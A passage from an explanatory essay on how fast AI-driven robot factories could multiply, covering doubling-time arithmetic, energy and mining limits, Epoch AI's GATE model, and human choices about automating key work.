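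Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as industry gains experience. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every *k* doublings, the time needed for all later doublings would add up to

*k × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2k years*

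By this formula, growth would become infinitely fast after 2 years if *k* is 1, or 10 years if *k* is 5, so physical limits would have to stop it earlier. The value of *k* also determines whether the number of robots could ever double in under a week. If *k* is 1, the number would have to grow only 64-fold to reach that speed. If *k* is 5, it would have to grow about a billionfold, and the robots would surely run out of materials or space first.

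Energy is one limit on how fast automated factories could multiply. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels can't double faster than its panels can collect the energy needed to make the next factory. Suppose the panels need two years to collect as much energy as it took to make them and everything they power. If all their output went into further growth, doubling would take at least 2 × ln 2 years, or about 1.4 years. Better panels or another source of power could shorten this, but doubling every few days would require equipment that took very little energy to make.

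Mines are another difficulty, because a large one takes years to open. Yearly doubling could still be possible if builders started early. If each mine took three years, the economy would need eight times today's mining capacity by the time new mines opened, so mines with seven times today's capacity would have to be under construction now. Somebody would have to pay for them before they produced anything, and the best deposits would run out first.

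*GATE* (2025) is a formal model of AI automation that Epoch AI offers as an online simulation. It includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to expand factories and computing quickly and so slow growth even when AI does much of the work. Nobody has seen such an economy, so the size of these costs is a guess, and a model like this is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting a date.

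The technology in the third stage is even harder to forecast. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* argues that almost nobody is estimating how long a given number of AI workers with given machines would take to develop a particular physical technology. Without such estimates, the claim that nanotechnology would quickly follow robot factories has much less support than the claim that robot factories could grow quickly.

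People would still have a choice in the first stage, because they would be doing the physical work. They could refuse to build the fully automatic factories, or keep human workers in the jobs that everything else depended on. Either choice would mean giving up some of the gains, as would Lee's proposal to keep AI away from key infrastructure, while rivals might not do the same.
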